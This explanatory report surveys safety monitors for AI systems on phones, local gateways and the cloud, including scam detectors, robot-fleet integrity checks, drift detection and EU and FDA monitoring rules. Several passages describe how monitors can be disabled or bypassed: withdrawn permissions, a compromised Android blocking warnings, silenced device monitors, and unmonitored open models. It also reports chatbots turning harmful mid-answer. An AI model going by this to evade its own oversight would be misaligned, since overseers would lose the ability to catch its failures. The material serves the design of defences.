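The journal *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases on seven models, and the Austrian newspaper Heute gives the same figure. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 of 21, though the two counts may well describe the same tests. In the February preprint, which covers six models, Johnson and Huo report 16 of 18 cases correct, or 15 of 16 excluding two borderline cases.

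Either way, the score is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the models turned bad immediately, so guessing "immediately" every time would have scored 13 of 18 in the preprint, only three fewer than the formula. Johnson and Huo also counted off-topic or garbled sentences as bad, and the small models they used, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, produce a lot of such text even when the user has no dangerous intent.

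The formula's result conflicted with the text's actual meaning in two of the preprint's cases, and both involved negation. The vectors for "The Earth is not flat" lie close to those for the flat-Earth answer, so the monitor would wrongly flag the correct sentence. Developers must also choose phrases for good and bad answers in every subject they want the monitor to cover.

In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, the main defence in modern assistants, and that the tests used only old, basic models. The preprint concedes that safety training could move the good and bad answers far enough apart to prevent the turn, at least for some prompts. Johnson replies that the tested models share the design of the leading ones and that the study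 included models with billions of parameters. The largest model in the preprint has 410 million parameters, so he may mean the seventh model, added later. The shared design is a reason to test the formula on current phone models, but it doesn't show that the formula works on them.

### Four weaknesses and the replies to them

The most familiar objection to local monitors is that devices have limited computing power. Google's Chrome browser, for instance, uses a small language model on the computer to look for signs of technical-support scams in web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Google Rolls Out On-Device AI Protections to Detect Scams in Chrome* (2025), Google runs the model sparingly and caps its use of the graphics processor. The usual solution, which Singapore's detector uses, is to run a light check first and a heavier one only on what the first flags. This saves power, but the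 second check is never run on scams that the first one misses. If the light check caught 80% of scams and the Gemma model recognised 95% of those, the phone would catch only 76% of all scams. Faster chips will help, but phone makers will also want to use them for larger main models, which may need better monitors.

A local monitor can also share the errors of the model it watches. In the landing experiment, heavy noise disrupted both the runway detector and the internal values that were supposed to reveal its failure. Dario and colleagues recommend first filtering out obviously unfamiliar images with a check that does not depend on the model. A rule that uses satellite positioning is even more independent, but because fog in the image doesn't affect it, it can't detect the fog either. An independent source reduces shared errors only if it also carries information about the hazard, and a small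 device may have room for only one good camera.

The third weakness is that a monitor on one device has limited information. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, described a victim who meets a scammer on social media, moves to a messaging app, takes a phone call and then sends money through a bank. She said in CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* that no single defender sees the whole chain, so a signal in one place should trigger action elsewhere. Reports from Pango users could supply some of those signals, but a victim who believes the scammer has no reason to report anything. Every extra signal that leaves the phone also weakens the privacy that made people willing to install the monitor.

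Finally, whoever controls the device may be able to switch the monitor off. Pango needs permission to read notifications and to show warnings, and its help page on permissions says users can withdraw either at any time. That is reasonable for an app that protects its own user, but a scammer could talk a victim through withdrawing them. A person who downloads an open language model can run it without a monitor.

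Machines that can hurt bystanders need monitors that are harder for their owners to disable. One option is to wire the brakes so that they release only while the monitor keeps sending a signal. If someone disables the monitor, the machine won't move. A determined owner could still fake the signal or rewire the brakes, but that takes more skill than changing a setting.

On phones, the nearest equivalent is to isolate the software. Google announced AISeal on 7 October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for personal data and the AI that uses it. The vault is a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the phone. The phone's hardware helps keep it separate from Android. Google designed it to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over all of Android. It can hold databases and AI assistants,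 but running large models inside it depends on "future integrations".

AISeal would protect a safety monitor only partly, and only if developers put the monitor inside its vault. Ang and Jiang do not list monitors among its uses. A compromised Android should find it much harder to inspect or alter a monitor there. But a monitor like Pango would still rely on Android to deliver notifications and display the warning, and an attacker who controlled Android could block both without breaking into the vault. The user could also withdraw the monitor's permissions.

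The protection would be stronger if the main model also ran inside the vault. AISeal has controls intended to let only the final answer out, so developers could require the monitor to approve each answer before release. An attacker in control of Android could then stop the assistant from working, but could not easily get an unchecked answer out of it. They could still install a different model outside the vault, with no monitor.

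## Monitors that run at a local gateway

A monitor at a gateway can compare the devices at its site and use a larger model than any of them could hold. It also keeps running when the internet connection fails, as long as the local network works.

*Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a single local server steered four mobile robots over Wi-Fi. The robots' own sensors had been removed, so the server located them through 30 fixed cameras. The robots travelled 1.3 km in 45 minutes. The server controlled the robots rather than monitoring them, but a monitor could use the same cameras to see round a shelf that blocks a robot's own view. Such a monitor would be too slow for the shortest deadlines, because the cameras took five pictures a second and a hazard could go unseen for up to 0.2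 s before any other delay. The test area also contained no people.

On average, only 3.5 of the 30 cameras were in use at any moment, so one server was enough. Demand on a safety monitor may not be spread out like this. A spill or a lighting failure could cause trouble for every robot in the same minute, so the gateway needs enough computing power to monitor them all at once.

A gateway on site may still depend on the internet. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need a connection to function, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries. The guidance advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud.

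### Finding a drifting robot by comparison

Suppose five robots share a warehouse floor and report their positions to a gateway. Robots A, B, C and D are at the corners of a rectangle 8 m long and 6 m wide, with A and D at the western end. Robot E reports that it is in the centre, but its wheels have been slipping and it is actually 1.5 m further east. E's own data look normal, because its reported path is smooth and its speed is normal.

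The robots also measure their distances from one another by radio. The gateway calculates the same distances from the robots' reported positions and compares them with the radio measurements.

| Pair | Distance from reported positions | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| E and A | 5.0 m | 6.3 m |
| E and D | 5.0 m | 6.3 m |
| E and B | 5.0 m | 3.9 m |
| E and C | 5.0 m | 3.9 m |
| The six pairs without E | 6, 8 or 10 m | The same |

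Every mismatch involves E, so an error in E's position alone would explain them all. But the measurements would be identical if E were right and the other four were all 1.5 m west of where they reported. The gateway flags E as faulty because one fault is usually more likely than four matching ones. That assumption is reasonable for slipping wheels but much less so for software, because several robots can share the same fault. If four robots had loaded a faulty map and E had not, the gateway would flag the only robot that was right. If all five had loaded it, every distance would match and the gateway would detect no fault.

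Slow drift also takes time to detect. If the measurements are noisy and the gateway only flags position errors above 30 cm, a robot that drifts 5 cm a minute goes unnoticed for six minutes.

*Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It looks for the fewest robots whose position errors would explain the mismatches. The researchers tested it on four real and three simulated drones, falsifying the satellite positions of one of each. The monitor ran on a ground station and detected both. However, a computer generated the distance measurements from the drones' tracked positions, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would work with real radios among metal shelves. In simulations of 20 drones, noisier measurements combined with an unsuitable setting made the estimated errors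 grow without limit.

Robots could also share this calculation among themselves. Vijay and colleagues designed the method to allow this, but their drone test used the central version. In both versions, the robots must measure one another reliably. In experiments for *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Modal Localization of Multi-Robots on Matrix Lie Groups* (2025), wheeled robots did this with printed markers, and lighting, vibration and uneven ground all affected the results.

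### A two-level monitor for connected devices

A gateway can compare devices without receiving all their raw data. *Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which each device checks its own outgoing messages and sends the gateway a short verdict every five seconds. The design is meant to detect cyberattacks on small connected devices, not mistakes by AI models, but the same division of work could suit both.

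The device checks that each message is not empty and is no longer than 30 bytes. It also checks that the message's timestamp is no more than 1 s earlier than the previous one and that at least 0.5 s separates the two messages. The number of bad messages determines the verdict and the response.

| Messages in five seconds | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more bad | Violation | Block |
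| One or two bad | Suspected violation | Ask for confirmation |
| None bad, but at least three close to the rate limit | Probably fine | Allow and log |
| Anything else | Fine | Allow |

Under its basic rule, the gateway then raises an alert if three different devices have each reported at least one suspected violation in the past 60 s. A stricter version requires two or three from each device.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the design on 359 messages from 12 emulated devices. Five devices behaved normally and sent a message about every two seconds. Two sent oversized messages, one falsified its timestamps, and one flooded the network with about five messages a second. The last three were a coordinated group that each behaved normally about 60% of the time and otherwise sent a mix of oversized and falsified messages. The results are counts of five-second periods.

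| Type of traffic | Flagged by the devices alone | Flagged with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized messages | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Falsified timestamps | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Flooding | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Coordinated group | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Normal traffic, flagged wrongly | 8 of 34 | 8 of 34 |

The gateway caught only two more periods of attack, but it also helped show which devices were attacking together. Each normal device had sent one or two suspected violations, so a single one was weak evidence of an attack. Under the basic rule, the gateway raised 18 alerts, each naming at least one normal device. When the rule required three suspected violations from each device, the gateway raised six alerts, all naming only attackers.

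That result is too favorable, because Kekatos and colleagues chose the number three using the same data. In a second run with 15 devices, requiring two was enough to remove the normal devices from the alerts, and requiring three cut the number of correct alerts from six to three. An operator at a new site would have to find the right number again. The false flags are less worrying, because they came from a log that recorded time only in whole seconds, which made some pairs of messages look simultaneous. In the second run, where this didn't happen, the devices wrongly flagged one normal period in 23.

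Sending the verdicts takes very little network capacity. Kekatos and colleagues estimate 200 bits a second for 1,000 devices, assuming one bit per verdict. With four possible verdicts, each one needs two bits, and real messages also carry addresses, but the total would still be tiny.

Both levels ran on one workstation in containers (isolated software environments), and the monitors analysed recorded messages afterwards. The test therefore didn't measure how the monitor performs on a small device busy with other work, or what happens when verdicts arrive late or get lost.

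An attacker might also silence a device's monitor. Kekatos and colleagues argue that one compromised device cannot hide a pattern that spans several. The rule needs suspicious messages from three devices, so this holds only if at least four are sending them before one is silenced. The design assumes that other security measures protect the monitors from such tampering.

Kekatos and colleagues suggest adapting the design to AI models by having a learned classifier on each device supply the "suspected violation" verdict. For example, a robot's unfamiliar-input detector might reject an odd image several times an hour. If the gateway received such rejections from three robots in the same aisle within a minute, there would be good reason to suspect smoke or a broken light.

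### Keeping the safety controller separate from the AI

A gateway that monitors a dangerous machine should not be the only thing able to stop it. Factories can use a separate safety controller, which is a simple computer or circuit with its own sensors and its own way to shut the machine down.

Suppose an AI model on the gateway controls the heating of a chemical tank to save energy. The tank normally runs at 90 °C and becomes dangerous at 120 °C. The safety controller has its own thermometer and cuts the heater's power at 110 °C. If the tank warms by another 4 °C after the power goes off, it peaks at 114 °C. A monitor on the gateway can watch for unusual trends and request an earlier shutdown, but it cannot change the 110 °C limit or switch the heater back on. Even if an attacker takes over the gateway, the safety controller cuts the power at 110 °C.

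This resembles the Simplex architecture, with the backup on separate hardware. Like Simplex, it covers only hazards that engineers can measure. If the AI adds the wrong ingredient, the temperature may stay normal until the mixture starts to react, and the reaction may then be too fast for cutting the heat to help.

A hospital could protect its drug pumps in a similar way. Each pump would enforce its own maximum dose, and a gateway would look for a ward where several pumps had received the same unusual setting.

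CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It is more open to small predictive models, some of which already run on local controllers to detect anomalies. It also wants a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's outputs fall below a set standard. Manual control requires staff who can run the plant without AI, and CISA warns that they may lose those skills.

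The guidance recommends designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent way in. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the machines through the AI. It also means a cloud monitor can analyse the data and warn staff but can't readily stop a machine, so the plant needs a local monitor or safety controller to do that. The guidance is voluntary and gives little detail on how to separate a safety controller from the AI, so engineers still need functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508.

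### When the gateway fails

One gateway fault can affect every attached device. In the warehouse trial, a server crash would have left all four robots without navigation. The server had a timeout that halted the controller when position updates stopped. It triggered twice, once after the software misidentified a robot and once after it misjudged a robot's direction. Because the timeout ran on the server, it might not have worked if the server crashed, so each robot would also need its own timer to stop it when commands stop arriving.

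If a gateway fails, a standby can take over, but a second full set of models may be too expensive. *FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller versions of the models as standbys. The most important models have a standby loaded in memory. For the others, the system loads the smallest version from disk after a failure and replaces it with a larger one when it can. In a test with 27 models, service returned after 175.5 ms on average, with a 0.6% loss of accuracy. For a safety monitor, the average accuracy loss could be misleading, because the smaller model might make its extra errors on the rare dangerous cases.

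Detecting a failure often takes longer than switching to a standby. *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge* (Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of failover on small computers connected by Wi-Fi. Each computer sent a signal every 50 ms to show that it was working. Because a missing signal might only mean a poor connection, the system waited for more evidence and took 1.5 s on average to detect a failure. Switching to a standby already in memory then took about 3 ms, while loading a model from disk could take up to 0.5 s. Another test on the Wi-Fi computers used a different detection method, which took about 6 s.

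A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 2.3 m in 1.5 s and 9 m in 6 s, so its onboard checks have to keep it safe during the switch. A shorter wait before switching would reduce the gap but cause more false alarms. If the first gateway was only slow, both gateways might send the same robot conflicting commands.

The standby also takes computing power from the programs already running on its machine. When Gudipaty and colleagues moved an image-recognition model to a computer that was running another, the moved model slowed by 17.2% and the other by 9.8%. A smaller version of the moved model ran faster than the original had, but it still slowed the other model by 8%. A monitor that only just meets its deadline could therefore start missing it when a different gateway fails and the standby starts running on the monitor's machine.

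The location of a standby also matters, because two gateways in the same cabinet may lose power together, and a standby model stored in the cloud can't be reached if the internet link has failed as well. Wu and colleagues simulated the loss of half of all sites at once and found that smaller standbys restored at least 39.3% more applications than full-size ones. Backup plans also have to cover the failure of the controller that detects faults and starts the standbys. Gudipaty and colleagues point out that most designs have only one such controller.

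### When a device moves out of range

Devices that move can cause problems even when every gateway works. In the warehouse trial, robots passed from one camera's view to the next through an area that both cameras covered. The server let only one robot at a time into each of these shared areas and made the others wait at the edge. This was fairly simple because all the cameras sent their pictures to the same server.

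Separate gateways would also have to exchange information. Suppose the stricter rule requires three suspected violations from each device within 60 s, and a robot sends two to one gateway, then moves into another's area and sends a third. Neither gateway has counted three, so neither counts the robot towards an alert. The first gateway could pass its recent verdicts to the second when the robot moves, but Kekatos and colleagues leave combining several gateways to future work.

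A method that compares neighbours must also work when the neighbours change. In the experiments for *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Cooperative Localization in Adversarial Environments* (2025), 17 robots could communicate only within a fixed radius, so their links could change as they moved. Vijay and colleagues found that these changes could make their calculation unstable, because it reused values from the previous set of links. To prevent this, they reset those values whenever they grew too large.

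A gateway also needs a rule for robots that stop sending verdicts. Such a robot may have driven out of range, or its monitor may have crashed. The two-level design raises an alert only on verdicts that arrive, so it would treat both cases as normal. A safer gateway would record "no verdict received" as a separate result and check whether a neighbouring gateway had connected to the robot.

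## What only monitoring in the cloud can detect

Some failures are so rare that a single device, or even a warehouse full of them, may never produce one. A central service that collects data from the entire fleet can find such failures within days. It can also detect slow changes that look like ordinary variation on any one machine.

### How long it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a failure happens at random with probability p in each hour of operation. The chance of getting through one hour without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 5%:

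e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is 1 in 100,000, n is 300,000 hours. A robot that works 10 hours a day would need 30,000 days, or about 82 years. Five robots sharing a gateway would need about 16 years. A fleet of 4,000 robots, working a total of 40,000 hours a day, would need 7.5 days.

The rule assumes that every hour carries the same risk. If the failure happens only on snow, the operator learns nothing about it from the hours a fleet works in July.

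It is also much easier to see one failure than to notice that failures have become more common. Suppose a software update doubles the failure rate to 2 in 100,000. The fleet would then average six failures in 7.5 days instead of three, but even at the old rate the chance of six or more is about 8%. Over 30 days it would average 24 instead of 12, and at the old rate the chance of 24 or more is less than 0.2%. The operator therefore needs about a month to be fairly sure that the rate has risen, and by then the update has caused about a dozen extra failures.

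### Tracing a slow change to its cause

Inputs and performance can also change gradually. Naveed and colleagues describe data drift, a change in the incoming data, and concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answers. For a delivery robot, fallen leaves that hide the kerb are data drift. Concept drift occurs if a city decides that blue lines now mark a cycle lane instead of parking spaces. The images look the same as before, so a detector of unfamiliar input would not flag them, and the robot would confidently do the wrong thing. An operator would have to learn of the change from the city or from the robot's mistakes.

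Data drift is easier to find, and comparing robots across a fleet can help explain it. When one robot starts rejecting more images, it is hard to tell from its data alone whether the cause is its camera, its street or the season. If the increase affects one type of camera in every city, the cause is probably the camera, but if it affects every camera in one city, the cause is probably something about that city. The comparison fails if the operator sent all the new cameras to the same city, because either cause would then produce the same data. Moving a few of those robots to other cities would distinguish the two causes.

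### Nazar

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that automates this search for image-recognition models on phones. Each time the model classifies an image, the phone checks the confidence score and treats a score below 0.9 as a sign of drift. It sends the result to the cloud with the phone's identity, its location, the time and the model version, and the cloud looks up the weather. The phone also uploads a sample of the images, 1% by default.

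A phone's verdict on whether a single image has drifted is unreliable. Hao and colleagues measured these verdicts with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of drifted images that get flagged. The best score was 0.73, on a test in which half the images had drifted, while flagging every image would have scored 0.67. Many verdicts together are still useful, because random mistakes spread across all the phones while a real cause concentrates flags in one group.

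Hao and colleagues explain the search with a log of five images from two phones:

| Phone | Weather | Location | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 2 | Clear | New York | No |
| 2 | Clear | New York | Yes |
| 2 | Snow | New York | Yes |
| 1 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Both snowy images got a flag, but only one of the three clear images did, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. New York also looks suspicious, with flags on two of its three images, compared with one of two for Helsinki. Nazar therefore tests whether snow already explains the New York result by counting the snowy images as unflagged. This leaves New York with one flag in three images, which is below the required share of 51%, so Nazar drops New York and keeps snow.

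The cloud then adapts the model to each cause separately. The cloud has no correct labels for the affected images, so it adjusts the model to make its predictions on them more confident. Only one kind of layer changes, so an update for a typical model is 0.4 MB instead of 92 MB. A phone in the snow, for example, uses the version adapted to snow. A careful operator would try each version on a small group of phones before sending it to all of them.

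In tests with artificial rain, snow and fog, Nazar identified the causes perfectly in seven of eight weather scenarios. On street photographs taken from cars in European cities, it improved accuracy by 15% on average over the alternatives. The tests made the causes easier to find, though, because the log always had a column for the true cause. Hao and colleagues added the bad weather to images on the days when the weather records showed it. They acknowledge that a faulty lens would be harder to find if the log did not record who made the lens. Nazar might then attribute the errors to the phone model or the city, and an engineer would have to investigate.

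A wrong diagnosis could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In a separate experiment, a model adapted to fog got 66.7% of foggy images right but only 26.8% of clean ones. A model adapted to clean images got 74.6% of the clean ones right.

Nazar detects problems by looking for low confidence, and it adapts the model by raising confidence. After adaptation, the detector flagged drifted images no more often than clean ones. Hao and colleagues present this as a success because the system should not keep reporting a cause it has dealt with. Accuracy usually did rise in their experiments, but the flags would also disappear if an adaptation made the model more confident without making it more accurate. An operator needs some correct labels to tell these cases apart.

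Nazar took 49.5 minutes on average from the start of the analysis to a finished update, and 46 seconds of that went to finding the causes. The 49.5 minutes exclude the time needed to collect enough flags and to deliver the update. In the main tests, Nazar ran its analysis about every two weeks.

### The failures that devices never upload

Uploading only what each device's monitor flags is cheaper than uploading everything, but the cloud then never receives the failures the monitor missed, which are the ones that matter most.

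Suppose a fleet processes a million images a day and its model is wrong on 10,000 of them. The monitors flag and upload 50,000 images, including 5,000 of the errors. Engineers who review the uploads can calculate that 10% of the flags were justified, but not that the monitors missed half the errors, because the other 5,000 are among the 950,000 images that stayed on the devices. If the monitors get worse and catch only 2,000 errors, the engineers may conclude that the model has improved.

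Singapore's scam detector has this limitation by design, because its optional reports cover only the scam patterns it detected.

Random sampling is the most direct remedy. If the devices also upload a random 1% of unflagged images, the engineers get 9,500 more images, including about 50 errors. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 5,000 missed errors, give or take roughly 1,400. Someone has to examine all 9,500 images to find those 50, which may cost more than uploading them. Avride's regular snapshots resemble this kind of sample.

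Random sampling is close to useless for rare failures. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular event, so the 4,000 robots that needed 7.5 days to produce a 1-in-100,000 failure would need 750 days to have a 95% chance of uploading one.

Incident reports fill part of this gap if something other than the monitor triggers them. A bump sensor, sudden braking, a complaint or a human taking control can prompt the device to upload the last 30 seconds of video. But these reports leave out failures that caused no harm. If no bus had been near the Tallinn crossing, the robot that misread the red light might have crossed without anybody reporting it.

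Sometimes the correct answer is known only later. A glucose sensor shows a few hours after lunch whether an insulin dose was too large, and a patient whose scan an AI model classified as clear may be diagnosed with cancer a year later. The operator can learn from these outcomes only if it kept the original input and can match it to the outcome. When a monitor stops a robot before a kerb, though, nobody finds out whether the robot would have stopped anyway, so false alarms and prevented accidents can look identical in the records.

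The following estimate shows how much network capacity each method uses. It assumes one camera that takes 30 pictures a second, 100 kB per compressed picture, and a 10-hour day.

| What each device uploads | Per device per day | 4,000 devices per day |
|---|---|---|
| All video | 108 GB | 432 TB |
| A random 1%, as 36 clips of 10 seconds | 1.1 GB | 4.3 TB |
| Five incident clips of 30 seconds | 0.45 GB | 1.8 TB |
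| One 100-byte verdict every second | 3.6 MB | 14 GB |

An operator could combine the last three, which would total about 1.5 GB per device per day, roughly 1.4% of the full video. Devices that return to a station at night could upload most of that data there.

### Pooling statistics without the raw data

Nazar's log records each phone's location every time somebody uses the app, and Hao and colleagues list better privacy protection as future work. One approach is federated analytics, in which each device calculates a statistic, such as the number of images it flagged, and the central service can read only the total for a group of devices.

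The devices can hide their individual counts with random masks that cancel out when the counts are added up. Suppose robots A, B and C flagged 2, 0 and 5 images. A and B privately agree on the number 40, which A adds to its count and B subtracts from its own. A and C do the same with 15, and B and C with 30.

- A sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57
- B sends 0 − 40 + 30 = −10
- C sends 5 − 15 − 30 = −40

The three messages add up to 7, the correct total, and no single message reveals a robot's count. Real systems use much larger random numbers. They also need a way to recover when a device goes offline halfway through, because its masks would no longer cancel.

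Nazar's search for causes mostly relies on counts, so phones could probably supply it with pooled totals for each combination of weather, place and phone model. But in the example above, the total of seven flags does not show that five came from C, which may have a broken camera. Investigators also could not open the images to see what went wrong, or later answer a question that needs counts the devices did not keep. If an engineer first suspects the lens in March, the fleet can start counting by lens then, but the February data may already be gone.

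A faulty or hostile device can also send a false count, which the masks make harder to find. Operators often add random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. The noise barely affects a count of 10,000, but it can hide a count of one, which may be all that a fleet produces in a week if the failure is rare.

A reasonable compromise is to pool statistics for routine monitoring and collect raw data after an incident if the owner consents. This again limits investigators to the cases that people notice and agree to share.

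### Models that run in the cloud

When the model runs in a data centre, the provider can check every request and answer. There is no need to select what to upload from a device, so the selection problem largely disappears, unless a customer's contract forbids the provider from keeping the data. The provider can also compare requests across customers. One user who asks how to disable a pump's alarm might be a repair technician, but the same unusual wording from 200 new accounts suggests an organised attempt.

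The provider may not see the effect of a model's output. If a language model drafts a discharge letter with the wrong dose, the provider has the text but does not know whether a nurse corrected it. If a robot requests a plan from a cloud model and receives "move forward", the provider does not know that the floor was wet unless the robot also sends that information.

Responsibility for medical AI is often split in this way. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and that the device maker may know little about its training data or design. This makes it hard to tell which part caused an error. According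 to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the device maker's own model. If the provider changes the foundation model, the advice from one hospital device could get worse without the provider seeing anything unusual in its general traffic. The device maker is better placed to notice if the hospital reports outcomes to it.

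### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not require the logs to be kept in a particular place, so they could stay on the device. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale, following a written plan. This duty is harder to satisfy without some central analysis, because the provider has to assess performance across all the systems it has sold.

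The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed the logging duty along with most other requirements for high-risk systems. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear when Article 72 applies, because it is in a different chapter from the provisions that the amendments postponed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology law, lists 2 August 2026 as the date when Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents, began to apply to AI in one group of regulated products. If that is right, the duty to monitor began two years before the duty to keep the logs that monitoring would use. However, the amendments also postponed Article 6, which defines a high-risk system, so a manufacturer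 could argue that Article 72 has little practical effect until Article 6 applies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template.

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the safety rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. Unfortunately, this gives manufacturers a reason to postpone major improvements.

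The European Union moved machinery, including factory robots, out of the AI Act's direct scope. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements matching the Act's to the machinery rules, including logging and post-market monitoring. Road vehicles, including robotaxis, also fall mainly under their own legislation.

### The FDA's position

In the United States, the FDA has recommended monitoring for AI devices in general but has not yet made its advice final. A draft quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* says that performance may degrade in use and that manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to such changes. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency published a draft in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life and put the final version on its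 priority list for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Even final guidance of this kind does not bind manufacturers.

The August discussion paper covers monitoring too, but it sets no requirements. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA had earlier requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency noted that manufacturers mostly assess devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict performance well once patients, equipment or clinical habits change, as RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports. Industry groups replied that existing duties, such as handling complaints and correcting faulty products, already provide a framework for this, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted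 devices*. The medical technology company Olympus took a similar view.

Using existing procedures, which include post-market surveillance, would save manufacturers from running two systems. But a manufacturer that relied mainly on complaints would have the selection problem again. A doctor who trusts an AI model's "no tumour found" has no reason to complain. The manufacturer would need to check a random sample of negative results, or follow up patients, to learn how many tumours the model missed.

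Some medical software also falls outside these duties. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), the FDA's January 2026 guidance will probably let more AI tools for clinical decisions reach users without FDA review. Commissioner Makary stressed monitoring after sale when he announced this lighter approach, but the agency's device rules cannot require it for software that the law no longer treats as a device.

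## Fast local checks with slower remote review

A device can decide the clear cases itself and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. This allows a quick reaction to obvious danger and better judgement when there is time to wait. It works well as long as doubtful cases are rare and occur on different devices at different times. But a power cut can produce doubtful cases on hundreds of devices within minutes, and then the reviewers fall behind.

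### Two thresholds

The local monitor gives each situation a risk score and compares it with a lower and an upper threshold:

- Below the lower threshold, the device proceeds.
- Above the upper threshold, it enters its fallback state at once, without waiting for advice.
- Between the two, it escalates the case and meanwhile slows down or holds its position. If no answer arrives within a set time, it enters the fallback state.

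The best thresholds depend on what each choice costs. Let p be the probability that proceeding would cause harm, H the cost of that harm, S the cost of stopping, and R the cost of a review, including the delay. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- pH for proceeding
- S for stopping
- R + pS for escalating, because the reviewer orders a stop only when the hazard is real

Escalating has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm, p, is between R ÷ (H − S) and 1 − R ÷ S. If the losses are 1,000 units for harm (H), 10 for a stop (S) and 1 for a review (R), the device should escalate whenever p is between about 0.1% and 90%.

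If the reviewers are busy and the delay raises the cost of a review to 5, the range for escalation shrinks to 0.5%–50%. At a cost of 9.9, the two thresholds meet at 1% and escalation is no longer worthwhile. A device with fixed thresholds would keep sending cases to reviewers who cannot answer in time.

The calculation assumes remote reviewers make no mistakes, so it overstates the benefit of remote review. It also needs a risk score that is a true probability, which few monitors can provide.

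### A drone that slows down while a language model decides

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, an early version of this design that uses a single threshold. A fast detector checks for anything unusual at every step, and a language model decides whether what it finds is dangerous. Because there is no upper threshold, the system has to wait for the language model's decision even when a hazard is obvious, although the robot moves cautiously in the meantime.

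The fast detector relies on embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Before the robot goes into service, the system stores an embedding for each of many normal observations, such as a description of a clear landing pad. In use, it computes the embedding e of each new observation and compares it with every stored embedding eᵢ:

anomaly score = −max (eᵢ·e) ÷ (|eᵢ| |e|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is high when none of the robot's past observations closely resembles the current one. In tests on written scenarios, Sinha and colleagues averaged over the five closest matches and set the threshold so that 95% of normal observations scored below it.

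That threshold flags about 5% of normal observations by design. A robot that checks ten times a second would flag one every two seconds on average, though probably in bursts, because consecutive observations are so similar. The language model has to dismiss all of these false alarms.

When the detector flags something, the language model receives a description of the scene and a list of possible responses. It can choose to continue or to intervene, such as by landing in a nearby field. The design assumes that the model's answer arrives within K time steps.

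Meanwhile, the planner must ensure the robot can still carry out whichever response the language model picks. At every step, it computes a normal route, plus a recovery route to each available safe place, and it requires the recovery routes to be identical for the first K steps. The robot follows that shared stretch while it waits for the model's choice.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 m/s, needs 1 m to stop, and may have to wait 1.5 s for an answer. One of its options is to stop in a bay 4 m ahead. At full speed it covers 3 m during the wait, which leaves exactly the 1 m it needs. If the bay is only 3 m ahead, the robot has to start slowing before the answer arrives. If the bay is 0.5 m ahead, the robot can't stop there, so the planner removes the bay from its options.

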